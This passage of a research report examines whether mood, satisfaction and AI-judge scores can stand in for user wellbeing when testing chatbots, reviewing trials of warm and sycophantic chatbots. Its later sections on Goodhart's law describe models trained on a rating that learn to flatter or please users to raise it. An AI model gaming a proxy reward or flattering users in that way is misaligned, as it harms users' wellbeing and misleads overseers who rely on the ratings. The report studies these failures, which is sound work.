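Each trial alone shows full capture. But a new change has a one-half chance of harming users, whether it raises mood by 1 point or 2. This could happen if a better mood led users of one version to go out and see friends, and users of another to stay in and chat.

A proxy can also fail Prentice's test and still predict the effect on wellbeing in every trial. In the second example, each change raises mood and wellbeing by the same amount through separate routes, but mood and wellbeing are unrelated among users of the same version. Mood fails the test because users with the same mood are better off with the new version. A company could safely use such a mood rating to compare versions, but not to find users who are struggling.

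Comparing effects across trials also doesn't require both measures to come from the same people, so a company can use this method to assess an AI judge that scores replies to a fixed set of prompts.

### How noise hides a good proxy

Schultzberg's main worked example is a customer-support chatbot. The proxy is the percentage of sampled replies that an AI judge considers correct, and the outcome is the percentage of customers whose problem is solved without a human agent and who don't come back within seven days. The company has records of 200 past changes.

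The true effects of these changes have a standard deviation of 2 points on the proxy and 0.3 on the outcome, with a true R² of 0.6. But the company sees only estimates, with standard errors of 1 point and 0.3 points. These errors lower the reliability of each set of estimates:

proxy: 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

outcome: 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.5

The company therefore observes an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Under IQWiG's cut-offs, noise has changed the proxy's rating from "unclear" to "not valid".

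If the company knows its standard errors, it can correct R² by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance of each set of effects and then recalculating. We can see the effect in simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measures. On average, the uncorrected R² was 0.37 too low and the corrected R² was 0.03 too high.

Wellbeing outcomes are likely to be noisy. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial with 2,000 people in each group estimates the effect with a standard error of 0.63 points. If the true effects of different changes have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the reliability of the estimated effects is only 0.47. Raising it to 0.8 would take about 9,000 people in each group.

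Measuring mood and wellbeing in the same volunteers creates the opposite problem. If one group happens to contain more cheerful people, its averages on both measures will be higher, and this shared error looks like evidence that the proxy works. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors made a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.98. The company could ask half the volunteers about mood and the other half about wellbeing, or use a model that accounts for the shared error, such as Daniels and Hughes's.

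Which trials are in the records also matters. If the company ran trials only of changes that had already raised mood in an earlier check, subtracting the noise can remove more variation than the records contain. Schultzberg gives a case where this makes a true R² of 0.6 appear to be 1.

### A rule for release, rejection and testing

With corrected figures, the support company can estimate the probability that a new change has a zero or harmful effect on the outcome, given its measured effect on the proxy. Schultzberg assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. The average past change raised the proxy by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05, so for a change that raises the proxy by 2.94 points, the prediction is

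0.05 + 0.093 × (2.94 − 0.5) = 0.28 points

The slope of 0.093 already accounts for noise in the new measurement. The prediction has a standard deviation of 0.22 points and is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so there is a 10 percent chance that the true effect is zero or worse.

If the company accepts that risk, it releases any change that scores above +2.94, the surrogate threshold effect. It rejects any change below −3.02, where the chance of a benefit is under 10 percent, and runs an A/B test on the rest. The table shows how much testing this saves at different levels of trial-level surrogacy.

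| True R² | Release above | Share released | Share rejected | Share still needing a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 | 14% | 6% | 81% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even an excellent proxy settles fewer than half the cases, because most changes have effects too small for us to be sure of their direction. The rule's reliability also depends on the records and assumptions behind it. When Schultzberg simulated records in which a fifth of the changes had a weaker link between proxy and outcome, 26 percent of the released changes had no benefit or did harm, although the rule was supposed to limit such releases to 10 percent. With only 100 past changes and a 5 percent limit, one in five sets of records produced a rule that exceeded the limit.

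For a wellbeing outcome, the company should also consider how large the harm could be. This rule treats a 10 percent chance of making users slightly less happy the same as a 10 percent chance of making them much lonelier, though the first may be acceptable when the second is not. The rule also leaves the company without outcome data on anything it releases untested, so later audits matter.

### An AI judge that treats two versions differently

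Random noise shrinks as the company adds test prompts, but a judge's bias does not. In the support example, the old version answers 63 percent of requests correctly and the new one 65 percent, a true gain of 2 points. The judge passes 90 percent of correct replies and, by mistake, 5 percent of incorrect ones. It therefore passes

old version: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55 percent

new version: 0.90 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 60.25 percent

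The measured gain is 1.70 points instead of 2. This error is harmless if it shrinks every change's effect by the same 15 percent, because R² is then unaffected.

Now suppose the new version writes in a style the judge likes less, so that the judge passes only 87 percent of its correct replies:

new version: 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30 percent

The judge now scores a version that is 2 points better as 0.25 points worse. Testing more prompts would not correct this error, and it would make the company more confident in the wrong result.

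A wellbeing company should worry at least as much about errors that favour a new version. If the new version were no better than the old one but sounded more caring, and the judge passed 8 percent of its bad replies instead of 5, the measured gain would be 1.11 points. Judges are known to favour text written by their own model, so changing the model can cause this bias. The company can detect and correct it by having people label a sample of replies from both versions. Response shift can bias mood ratings similarly.

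### A test on real headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a news site that ran thousands of randomized tests of its headlines. An AI judge rated from 0 to 100 how clearly readers could tell from each headline what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The analysis used 183 pairs of headlines, one from each test.

The corrected R² was only 0.023. Noise wasn't the main problem, since the reliabilities were 0.93 for the judge and 0.74 for clicks. For a 10 percent risk, the release threshold was 134 points, but the largest possible difference is 100, so the rule sent every headline to an A/B test instead of releasing it.

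The result isn't evidence against using AI judges as proxies for wellbeing, because the outcome was clicks, and a self-explanatory headline may give people less reason to click. It does show that a precise, sensible-looking measure can be nearly useless for predicting a particular outcome, and that researchers can use the method to detect this rather than approve changes anyway.

### What industry methods assume

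Athey and colleagues' surrogate index combines several short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. A company can fit it to the records of earlier users and apply it to its next trial, without an archive of past experiments. But the company has to assume that the measures together capture the new version's whole effect on the long-term outcome, and that the relationship between the measures and the outcome is the same as it was for earlier users. Both assumptions are hard to believe when a chatbot behaves in a new way.

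A company that has past trials can check the index against them. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which predictions from 14 days of data agreed with 63-day outcomes 95 percent of the time. But only 79 percent of the launches the index recommended were right. An error rate of about one in five may be tolerable for a streaming service, but it would be high for a product that people turn to in distress.

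Nilesh Tripuraneni and colleagues instead choose the proxy by its record in past A/B tests, and Schultzberg notes that their method allows for noise. The best choice depends on the size of the next test, because a small test needs a steady measure, while a large one can use a noisier measure that follows the outcome more closely. The method requires the next experiment to resemble the past ones, but it doesn't require the proxy to capture the full effect on the outcome.

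PROXIMA, Amudala's own method, scores a proxy from 0 to 1:

score = 0.6 × (r + 1)/2 + 0.2 × direction + 0.2 × (1 − fragility)

Here r is the correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the outcome. Direction is the share of experiments in which both effects have the same sign. Fragility is the share of user groups in which the proxy moves the opposite way from the overall outcome.

The published test of this score is weak. Amudala randomly divided one advertising trial of 14 million people into 50 parts and treated each part as an experiment. All 50 therefore tested the same advertising. It raised the outcome every time, so any proxy it also raised was certain to get the direction right. One proxy scored 0.65 even though its effects were slightly negatively correlated with the outcome's (−0.16) and it would have failed outright by IQWiG's cut-offs.

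Checking groups of users separately is still a good idea, since mood might predict wellbeing for people who live with family but not for people who live alone. But a company should compare each group's mood with that group's own wellbeing. PROXIMA compares each group's mood with the average outcome for all users. If a chatbot made one group sadder and worse off while helping other users, PROXIMA would count that group as fragile, even though mood correctly predicted its members' wellbeing.

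Meta's *proxymate* makes fewer assumptions because it tests for problems before correcting them. It checks whether the people with outcome data represent all users, whether the proxy tracks the outcome person by person, whether it gives the right average within one setting, and whether the relationship is stable across settings. The stability check is the closest to trial-level surrogacy, and Meta used it in three of the paper's six applications. In two of the six, the checks led Meta to reject every candidate proxy. One rejection stopped the company from using a personalization model trained on biased outcomes. The paper also proves that correcting an already adequate proxy makes its estimates less accurate, so a company shouldn't apply corrections by default.

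### False validity from pooling unlike changes

All the methods that learn from past trials become more precise as the number of trials grows, but putting every change the company has tested into one analysis can make a worthless proxy look excellent. Suppose that prompt edits have no effect on mood or wellbeing on average, while new models raise both by 6 points on average. Within each type, the effects of individual changes vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the effects on mood and wellbeing are unrelated.

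R² is zero among prompt edits and among new models. But if the company has tested equal numbers of each and pools them, R² is 0.81, and mood would easily pass as a valid proxy. The pooled line shows only that new models do more good than prompt edits. If the company then used mood to choose between two prompt edits, it would do no better than chance.

In a less extreme simulation, Schultzberg combined one type of change with an R² of 0.72 and another with an R² of 0.02. The pooled R² was 0.27, which was accurate for neither type. When a rule fitted to the pooled data was applied to the weaker type, 10.6 percent of the changes it released without a test had no benefit or did harm, above the promised limit of 5 percent. A rule fitted only to the weaker type would have released none of its changes without a test.

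Pooling can also make a useful measure look harmful. Chen and colleagues ran a pilot with 14 sales conversations, some by human agents and some by an AI. Higher scores from the judge went with fewer sales, mainly because the AI scored well but sold nothing, while the team had chosen the human conversations from completed sales. In their later study of 60 conversations, all by human agents, higher scores went with more sales. The pilot pooled conversations rather than trials, but pooling unlike trials can mislead in the same way.

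The company should therefore define its intervention class before looking at the results. Schultzberg suggests fitting a separate line to each type of change and testing whether the slopes differ, then checking whether each line predicts trials left out of the fitting. Grouping changes by the part of the software they affect may not be enough, because IQWiG warns that the mode of action matters too. For example, one prompt edit can raise mood by making the AI give better advice, and another by making it agree with the user more.

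The evidence for a class can also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease worsened once predicted effects on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link weakened because patients by then had better treatments available after the disease worsened. Chatbots and the ways people use them change faster than cancer care, so chatbot trials may lose their value within a year or two.

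Dividing trials into narrow classes leaves few in each. As a compromise, Bujkiewicz and colleagues describe statistical models that estimate a separate relationship for each class but also draw on data from other classes to the extent that they are similar. These models need a fairly large number of trials from at least three classes. A company with twenty trials of new AI models and three of prompt edits can't use them yet. It has to keep measuring wellbeing when it tests prompt edits, even if mood has accurately predicted how new AI models affect wellbeing.

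## What chatbot trials show about mood, satisfaction and wellbeing

A company with no trials of its own can start with published ones. Hardly any were designed to validate a proxy, but several measured both a possible proxy, such as likeability ratings or time spent, and an outcome closer to wellbeing. They can give some idea of whether the outcome changes when the proxy does.

### A warmer chatbot

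The most useful trial for this purpose varied how friendly a chatbot was. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta lets others download and modify. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, and the team found a direction in those numbers that separates friendly, relationship-seeking replies from cold, formal ones. Adding this "steering vector" while the model writes makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. The team could therefore set the warmth at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The warmer versions made jokes, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and wrote as though they were getting to know the user.

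The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults who matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each person to talk to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized the topic (either personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

After each conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. Those who discussed emotional topics also reported their mood before and after. At the start and end of the month, everyone answered the WHO-5 and short questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined these answers into an emotional health score and a social health score. The table compares the two warm versions of the chatbot with the two cold ones.

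| Measure | Warm minus cold | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 points | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Likeable | +5.44 points | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpful | +0.22 points | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.53 points | 1.37 to 3.69 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Three plausible proxies clearly rose, but neither outcome detectably changed. The trial was large enough to make a gain in emotional health of more than 0.05 SD unlikely (about 1 point on a WHO-5 with a standard deviation of 20). A company that expected each one-point rise in mood to add 0.02 SD of wellbeing would have predicted a gain of 0.05 SD, right at that limit. This comparison is rough, because only half the participants reported their mood. Prentice's criteria don't help here, because they assume a treatment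 that affects the outcome.

The result applies to short, paid chatbot conversations with members of the general public. It doesn't rule out larger effects, good or bad, among people who are isolated or who talk to a chatbot for hours. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. At those rates, a company that ran the test for one working week would have measured an advantage of about 10 points, more than twice the gap at the end of the month.

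Engagement and attachment to the chatbot both peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5. Engagement was lower at 1, where people seem to have found the chatbot's displays of emotion excessive. A company that added warmth until its ratings stopped rising would therefore end up near the setting that produced the strongest attachment. Commercial models may already be close to it. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median model from 2025 was about as warm as their own model set to 0.28.

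People randomly assigned to discuss emotional matters found the chatbot 2.1 points more likeable than those assigned to discuss policy, but 4.3 points less helpful, and they ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (−0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.11 to −0.01). Helpfulness therefore moved in the same direction as emotional health, while likeability moved in the opposite direction. Helpfulness also matched emotional health better than likeability did in the comparison of warm and cold versions, where neither helpfulness nor emotional health changed. Two comparisons are far too few to validate a helpfulness rating, but they are a reason to include one among the candidates.

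### Wanting without liking

Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the desire to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people can come to want something more while enjoying it less. As proxies, likeability ratings measure liking, while return visits are closer to a measure of wanting. Return visits can therefore stay high among people who no longer enjoy the product, a pattern this reference calls dependence.

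Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. Sadness was 6.0 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose over the month in every group, and faster with the warm versions, even though people found them less appealing as time went on. People also came to feel less understood by the chatbot. At the end of the month, those who had used a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

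Some of the rise in sadness may be due to the study ending. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. Sadness about that isn't necessarily a bad sign, because people can be sad to lose something they enjoyed.

The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
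|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat rising wanting combined with falling liking as a sign that dependence may be forming. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a warm version to policy discussions with a cold one.

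The one-in-23 estimate is less certain than it sounds. It comes from a one-sided test with a P value of 0.025, so a standard two-sided test would put it right at the 5 percent threshold. The classification also uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny drop in liking counts the same as a large one. Wanting rose for most people, while liking fell mainly for those with warm versions. Some of the extra cases may therefore be people who got slightly bored with a friendly chatbot and were slightly sad when the study ended.

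The research did not randomize its comparison between people who had twenty conversations with the chatbot over a month and a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to it once and answered the questionnaires again about a month later. People who signed up for a month of daily sessions may have differed from those who signed up for one, so this comparison is only suggestive. The comparisons between warm and cold versions don't have this problem. At the end of each study, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who had used it for a month, 44 percent did so, and their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people who had used it once. Compared with the single-conversation group, people who discussed policy for a month had better emotional health (+0.09 SD), and those who discussed emotional matters had about the same. If the groups were comparable,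 this would suggest that emotional conversations do no harm but displace something better.

### Flattering replies and satisfaction with other people

Warmth does little harm compared with flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot. Half got a version that endorsed their actions and half got one that didn't. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic version were about 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, with sycophantic replies making people 43 to 62 percent more convinced that they were in the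 right and 21 to 28 percent less willing to make amends. These effects were similar whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and whether people thought a human or an AI had written it.

Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A company choosing between the two versions by satisfaction score would have picked the one that made people less inclined to apologize.

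That is bad for the other person in the argument, but it isn't a measure of the user's wellbeing. The researchers asked about intentions immediately after the conversation, and a user who doesn't apologize might lose a good friend or end a bad friendship. The paper's title also uses "dependence" in a weaker sense than this report does, because participants who wanted to return had enjoyed the conversation.

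*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal problems. The researchers chose problems where uncritical support could do harm, such as considering ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

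People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who used the neutral one. But their emotional wellbeing over the three weeks was no different, and they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This difference of 0.20 SD was larger than any effect on emotional or social health in the trial of warm and cold chatbots. The helpfulness rating was a comparatively good proxy in that trial but a misleading one here.

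It is unclear how much worse off these people were. They spent as much time with others as the neutral group did. The researchers suggest that feeling effortlessly understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic chatbot. If this explanation is right, the fall in satisfaction is partly a response shift. A hedonist would still count it as a loss if people now enjoy their friends less, but not if they only rate them more harshly.

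The satisfaction result also needs replication, because the researchers registered it in advance as exploratory and measured many other outcomes. They found no significant difference in how well people felt understood by others or in how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so the weekly satisfaction scores can't show whether the neutral chatbot had an effect of its own.

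In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. "Which would you rather keep talking to?" and "Which gave better advice?" are therefore different proxies, and a company that asks only the first will tend to favour flattery.

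### Advice that people follow

Following a chatbot's advice looks like a more demanding proxy for wellbeing than liking the chatbot, because it requires action. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 UK adults, who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group, who had also received some suggestions.

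Discussing a problem did not improve wellbeing. On a score combining about ten questionnaires, people who had done so were 0.09 units worse off than the control group right after the conversation and no different at follow-up (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, the two groups gave similar answers.

Within the advice group, however, those who followed the advice had gained 0.11 units more wellbeing by follow-up than those who didn't. A similar gap, of 0.17 units, appeared among people who had talked about hobbies. The likely reason is that people who are ready to make changes both act on suggestions and feel better. A company would find this individual-level association in its own data and could easily mistake it for proof that the advice worked.

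The null result doesn't prove that the advice was useless, though. Suppose that following it really did cause the full gain of 0.11. The advice group had 16 percentage points more followers than the control group, so its average wellbeing would have been higher by only

0.16 × 0.11 = 0.02 units

The trial could not have detected that. When an intervention changes a proxy only modestly, even a trial with thousands of people may not show whether the outcome also changed.

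Personalizing the advice did improve both measures. When chatbots had access to the user's questionnaire answers and personal details, the share of people who followed the advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, and wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 units higher (interval 0.01 to 0.08) than with chatbots that lacked those details. Even so, people who got personalized advice did no better than people who had chatted about hobbies.

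Other trials of personalization got different results. In the trial of warm and cold versions, a memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on ratings or health. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had no information about the user, one had a record of previous days' conversations, and one had a summary of the user's answers to a long survey. After the first session, people with either personalized version were less inclined to take its advice than people with the unpersonalized one, perhaps because they found it unsettling that a chatbot they had just met already had details of their lives. Personalization had no significant effect on how close people felt to the chatbot or how much they regretted what they had shared.

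In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness and perceived usefulness rose day by day in all three groups. Comfort with asking people for advice fell in all but the group whose chatbot had the survey answers. That group ended the week 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts for advice than the group with the ordinary chatbot. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the changes over time could have causes other than the chatbot. The trial did not measure general wellbeing.

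### Time spent and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

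People who used the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who used text. At the end of the month, they were also slightly less lonely than the text users, by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot, by 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. At first sight, more time spent went with greater wellbeing.

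But these effects come from an analysis that compares people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, and the voice itself changed how much time they spent. Like comparing people in the same mood, this loses some of the benefit of randomization. If the engaging voice harmed people by keeping them talking longer, the analysis would leave that harm out. A company needs to know the total effect of the voice, including any effect of people using the chatbot more.

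Comparing individuals gives a less favourable picture of time spent. People who used ChatGPT longest each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long each person used it, so some people may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were having a bad month for other reasons.

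Across the whole trial, loneliness and socializing with other people both fell slightly. Every participant had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether it caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

In a companion study, Phang and colleagues looked for similar patterns among ordinary ChatGPT users by comparing 1,743 survey responses from very heavy users of its voice mode with 2,333 from a random sample of voice users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, though the heavy users were a little more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority in each group saw it as a friend. The survey was a voluntary pop-up on the website, so people with the strongest feelings may be over- or under-represented.

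*Living with AI Companions* has the longest follow-up. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company.

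The study can't establish that, even though it accounts for people's wellbeing at the start. Chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing all come from the same second survey, so the data don't show which changed first. A person who loses a partner or moves to a new city may see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot at the same time. More than 60 percent of the original sample didn't return, and the statistical correction for this can't fully replace the missing answers. The estimated effect through time with people is also small, about 0.02 SD of wellbeing for each SD of earlier or current chatbot involvement. The study does make it plausible that chatbot use has the side effect of reducing time with friends, which a trial should measure directly.

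### Evidence of benefit

Other trials are more encouraging. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as journaling, walking outdoors or complimenting someone. Researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app had more positive feelings (0.33 SD) and did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing. In this trial, a measure of mood and broader measures of wellbeing moved in the same direction.

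The app didn't detectably reduce negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress, perhaps because most of the students weren't ill. The P values for the gains over time lay between 0.02 and 0.05, which is not strong evidence when a trial tests this many outcomes. Students also knew whether they had the app. If those who had it reported feeling better because they expected to, their mood and flourishing scores would rise together, making mood look like a better proxy than it is. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

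*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews trials of companion apps. It reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't build up, so the companion seems to ease loneliness temporarily rather than resolve it. In a different trial, texting every day with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. A loneliness rating taken straight after a conversation could fail to show this difference.

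Trials have also looked for serious harm and not found it. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 6 to 8 percent of people in each group had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at follow-up, and this was no more common after advice than after a chat about hobbies. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but the researchers also used a filter to block harmful replies. Without it, 22 participants would have seen at least one. A trial of this size would also miss a harm that affects one user in several thousand, and at that rate a product with hundreds of millions of users could harm many people.

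### The paired effects

The table shows the main effects on possible proxies alongside the effects on outcomes. Some results in the last column, such as willingness to make amends, are only loosely connected to wellbeing.

| Trial | Comparison | Effect on possible proxy | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | Engaging +7.4, likeable +5.4, mood +2.5 (out of 100) | Emotional health 0.00 SD, social health +0.04 SD (neither significant) |
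| Same trial | Emotional or policy topics | Likeable +2.1, helpful −4.3 | Emotional health −0.06 SD |
| Luettgau and colleagues, 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or hobbies | Followed advice +16 percentage points | Wellbeing −0.02 units (no clear effect) |
| Same trial | Advice with or without personal details | Followed advice +4 percentage points | Wellbeing +0.05 units |
| Fang and colleagues, 4 weeks | Engaging voice or text | Time +1.8 minutes a day | Loneliness −0.03 points out of 4, at equal time spent |
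| Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Felt more understood, found it more helpful | Satisfaction with social contact −0.20 SD, no difference in emotional wellbeing |
| Cheng and colleagues, one chat | Sycophantic chatbot or not | Higher quality, trust and wish to return | Willingness to make amends −10% |
| Akbulut and colleagues, 5 days | Survey answers or no personal data | No clear effect on closeness | Comfort asking experts for advice +0.30 points |
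| *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 6 weeks | Flourish app or waiting list | Positive feelings +0.33 SD | Flourishing slightly better, no effect on depression or anxiety |

This table gives little support for using mood and satisfaction as proxies for wellbeing. When people liked one chatbot more than another, they were not detectably better off, and in two trials they did worse on an important outcome. Both measures clearly improved only when researchers compared an app with no app, or added personal details to advice.

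### Why the table can't yield a trial-level R²

Fitting a line to these nine rows would not give a valid trial-level R², because that requires every trial to measure the same proxy and the same outcome, and these trials don't. Likeability ratings, minutes of use and advice followed have no common scale. Converting everything to standard deviations would make the numbers look comparable, but loneliness and willingness to apologize would still be different outcomes.

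The interventions aren't all of one class either, so pooling them could make mood look like a valid proxy for wellbeing when it isn't. A line through the Flourish trial and the trial of warm and cold chatbots would slope upwards, but only because an app full of activities did more good than a friendlier chatbot. Even interventions with the same label can differ. "Personalization" made people more likely to follow advice in one trial and less inclined to take it in another.

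Noise would be a problem even if the measures matched. In the trial of warm and cold versions, the estimated effect on emotional health has a standard error of about 0.025 SD. If the true effects of different chatbot changes vary by 0.03 SD, an estimate with that standard error has a reliability of 0.59. Most of the other trials were smaller.

That same trial comes closest to providing a proper set of comparable changes. Its five versions share the same model, ratings and health questionnaires, so a researcher could pair each version's effect on likeability with its effect on emotional health. But the versions differ only in warmth, which had no detectable effect on emotional health. The resulting R² would mostly reflect noise, and it would not show what happens when a company changes the advice a chatbot gives or trains it to earn higher ratings.

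## Why a validated proxy can fail when a model is trained to raise it

Suppose the company has run dozens of trials, and for one class of interventions, the effect on the mood rating accurately predicts the effect on the WHO-5. It then trains a chatbot to raise the mood rating. The earlier evidence may not apply to this chatbot, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the rating, including behaviour that no earlier version showed.

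### A fixed drug and a changing chatbot

A drug doesn't change during an outcome trial, and flecainide had the same effect on the heart whichever proxy doctors recorded. But each training update changes a chatbot to raise its score on the proxy, so flaws in the proxy shape how it behaves.

The method for predicting one change from past ones assumes that the new and past changes are all random draws from the same population, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. Prompt edits that engineers wrote to fix various faults might roughly satisfy it. A model trained on the mood rating doesn't, because training selected it from a vast number of possible models for its high rating. The problem may be visible in the data, for example if past changes moved mood by between −1 and +3 points and training moves it by 12. The regression line then has no data near the new model.

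Medicine differs in degree, since drug developers also select compounds by their effect on a biomarker, as the makers of pelacarsen did with Lp(a). But they had finished selecting the compound before the outcome trial began, and the molecule could not adapt to how doctors measured its effects. A company that trains a chatbot on mood ratings and also uses mood ratings to decide whether to release it has no outcome trial that could show the proxy has failed.

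### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the statistical link between a proxy and a goal.

Noise in a measure is enough to cause *regressional* failure. The chatbot version with the highest average mood rating probably owes part of its lead to luck, such as a week in which its users happened to be cheerful. Its true effect will tend to be smaller than its score suggests, though still better than average. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is just the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure, and that the term "Goodhart's law" should be kept for cases where something unexpected goes wrong. Regressional failure is the easiest kind to deal with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a company that knows how noisy its measure is can use Bayes' rule to discount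 the score.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimization pushes a proxy outside the range in which anyone has observed its link to the goal. Suppose earlier chatbots encouraged users in 10 to 40 percent of their replies, and within that range more encouragement improved both mood and wellbeing, so that a straight line fits the data well. Training on mood then produces a chatbot that encourages users in 95 percent of its replies, including those about bad plans. The line was an approximation, and it no longer holds. Conditions can also change abruptly, for example once conversations run so late that users lose sleep. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate, because it doesn't show up in typical behaviour.

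*Causal* failure happens when an action changes the proxy without changing the goal. People whose lives are going well may write longer, livelier messages, so an AI judge could reasonably treat lively messages as a sign of wellbeing. But a chatbot that asks playful questions will get livelier messages without improving anyone's life. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything.

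*Adversarial* failure involves someone else with their own goals. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras for the money. At the chatbot company, a product team whose bonus depends on the mood rating might ask for ratings only after cheerful conversations. A trained model can have a similar effect if it learns which users reward flattery, as models have done in experiments on user approval.

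### Choosing the best of 16 answers

A small calculation shows how much the type of error matters. Suppose a chatbot drafts 16 answers to a message and sends the one with the highest score. The benefit of each answer to the user follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score adds independent noise with the same spread:

score = benefit + noise

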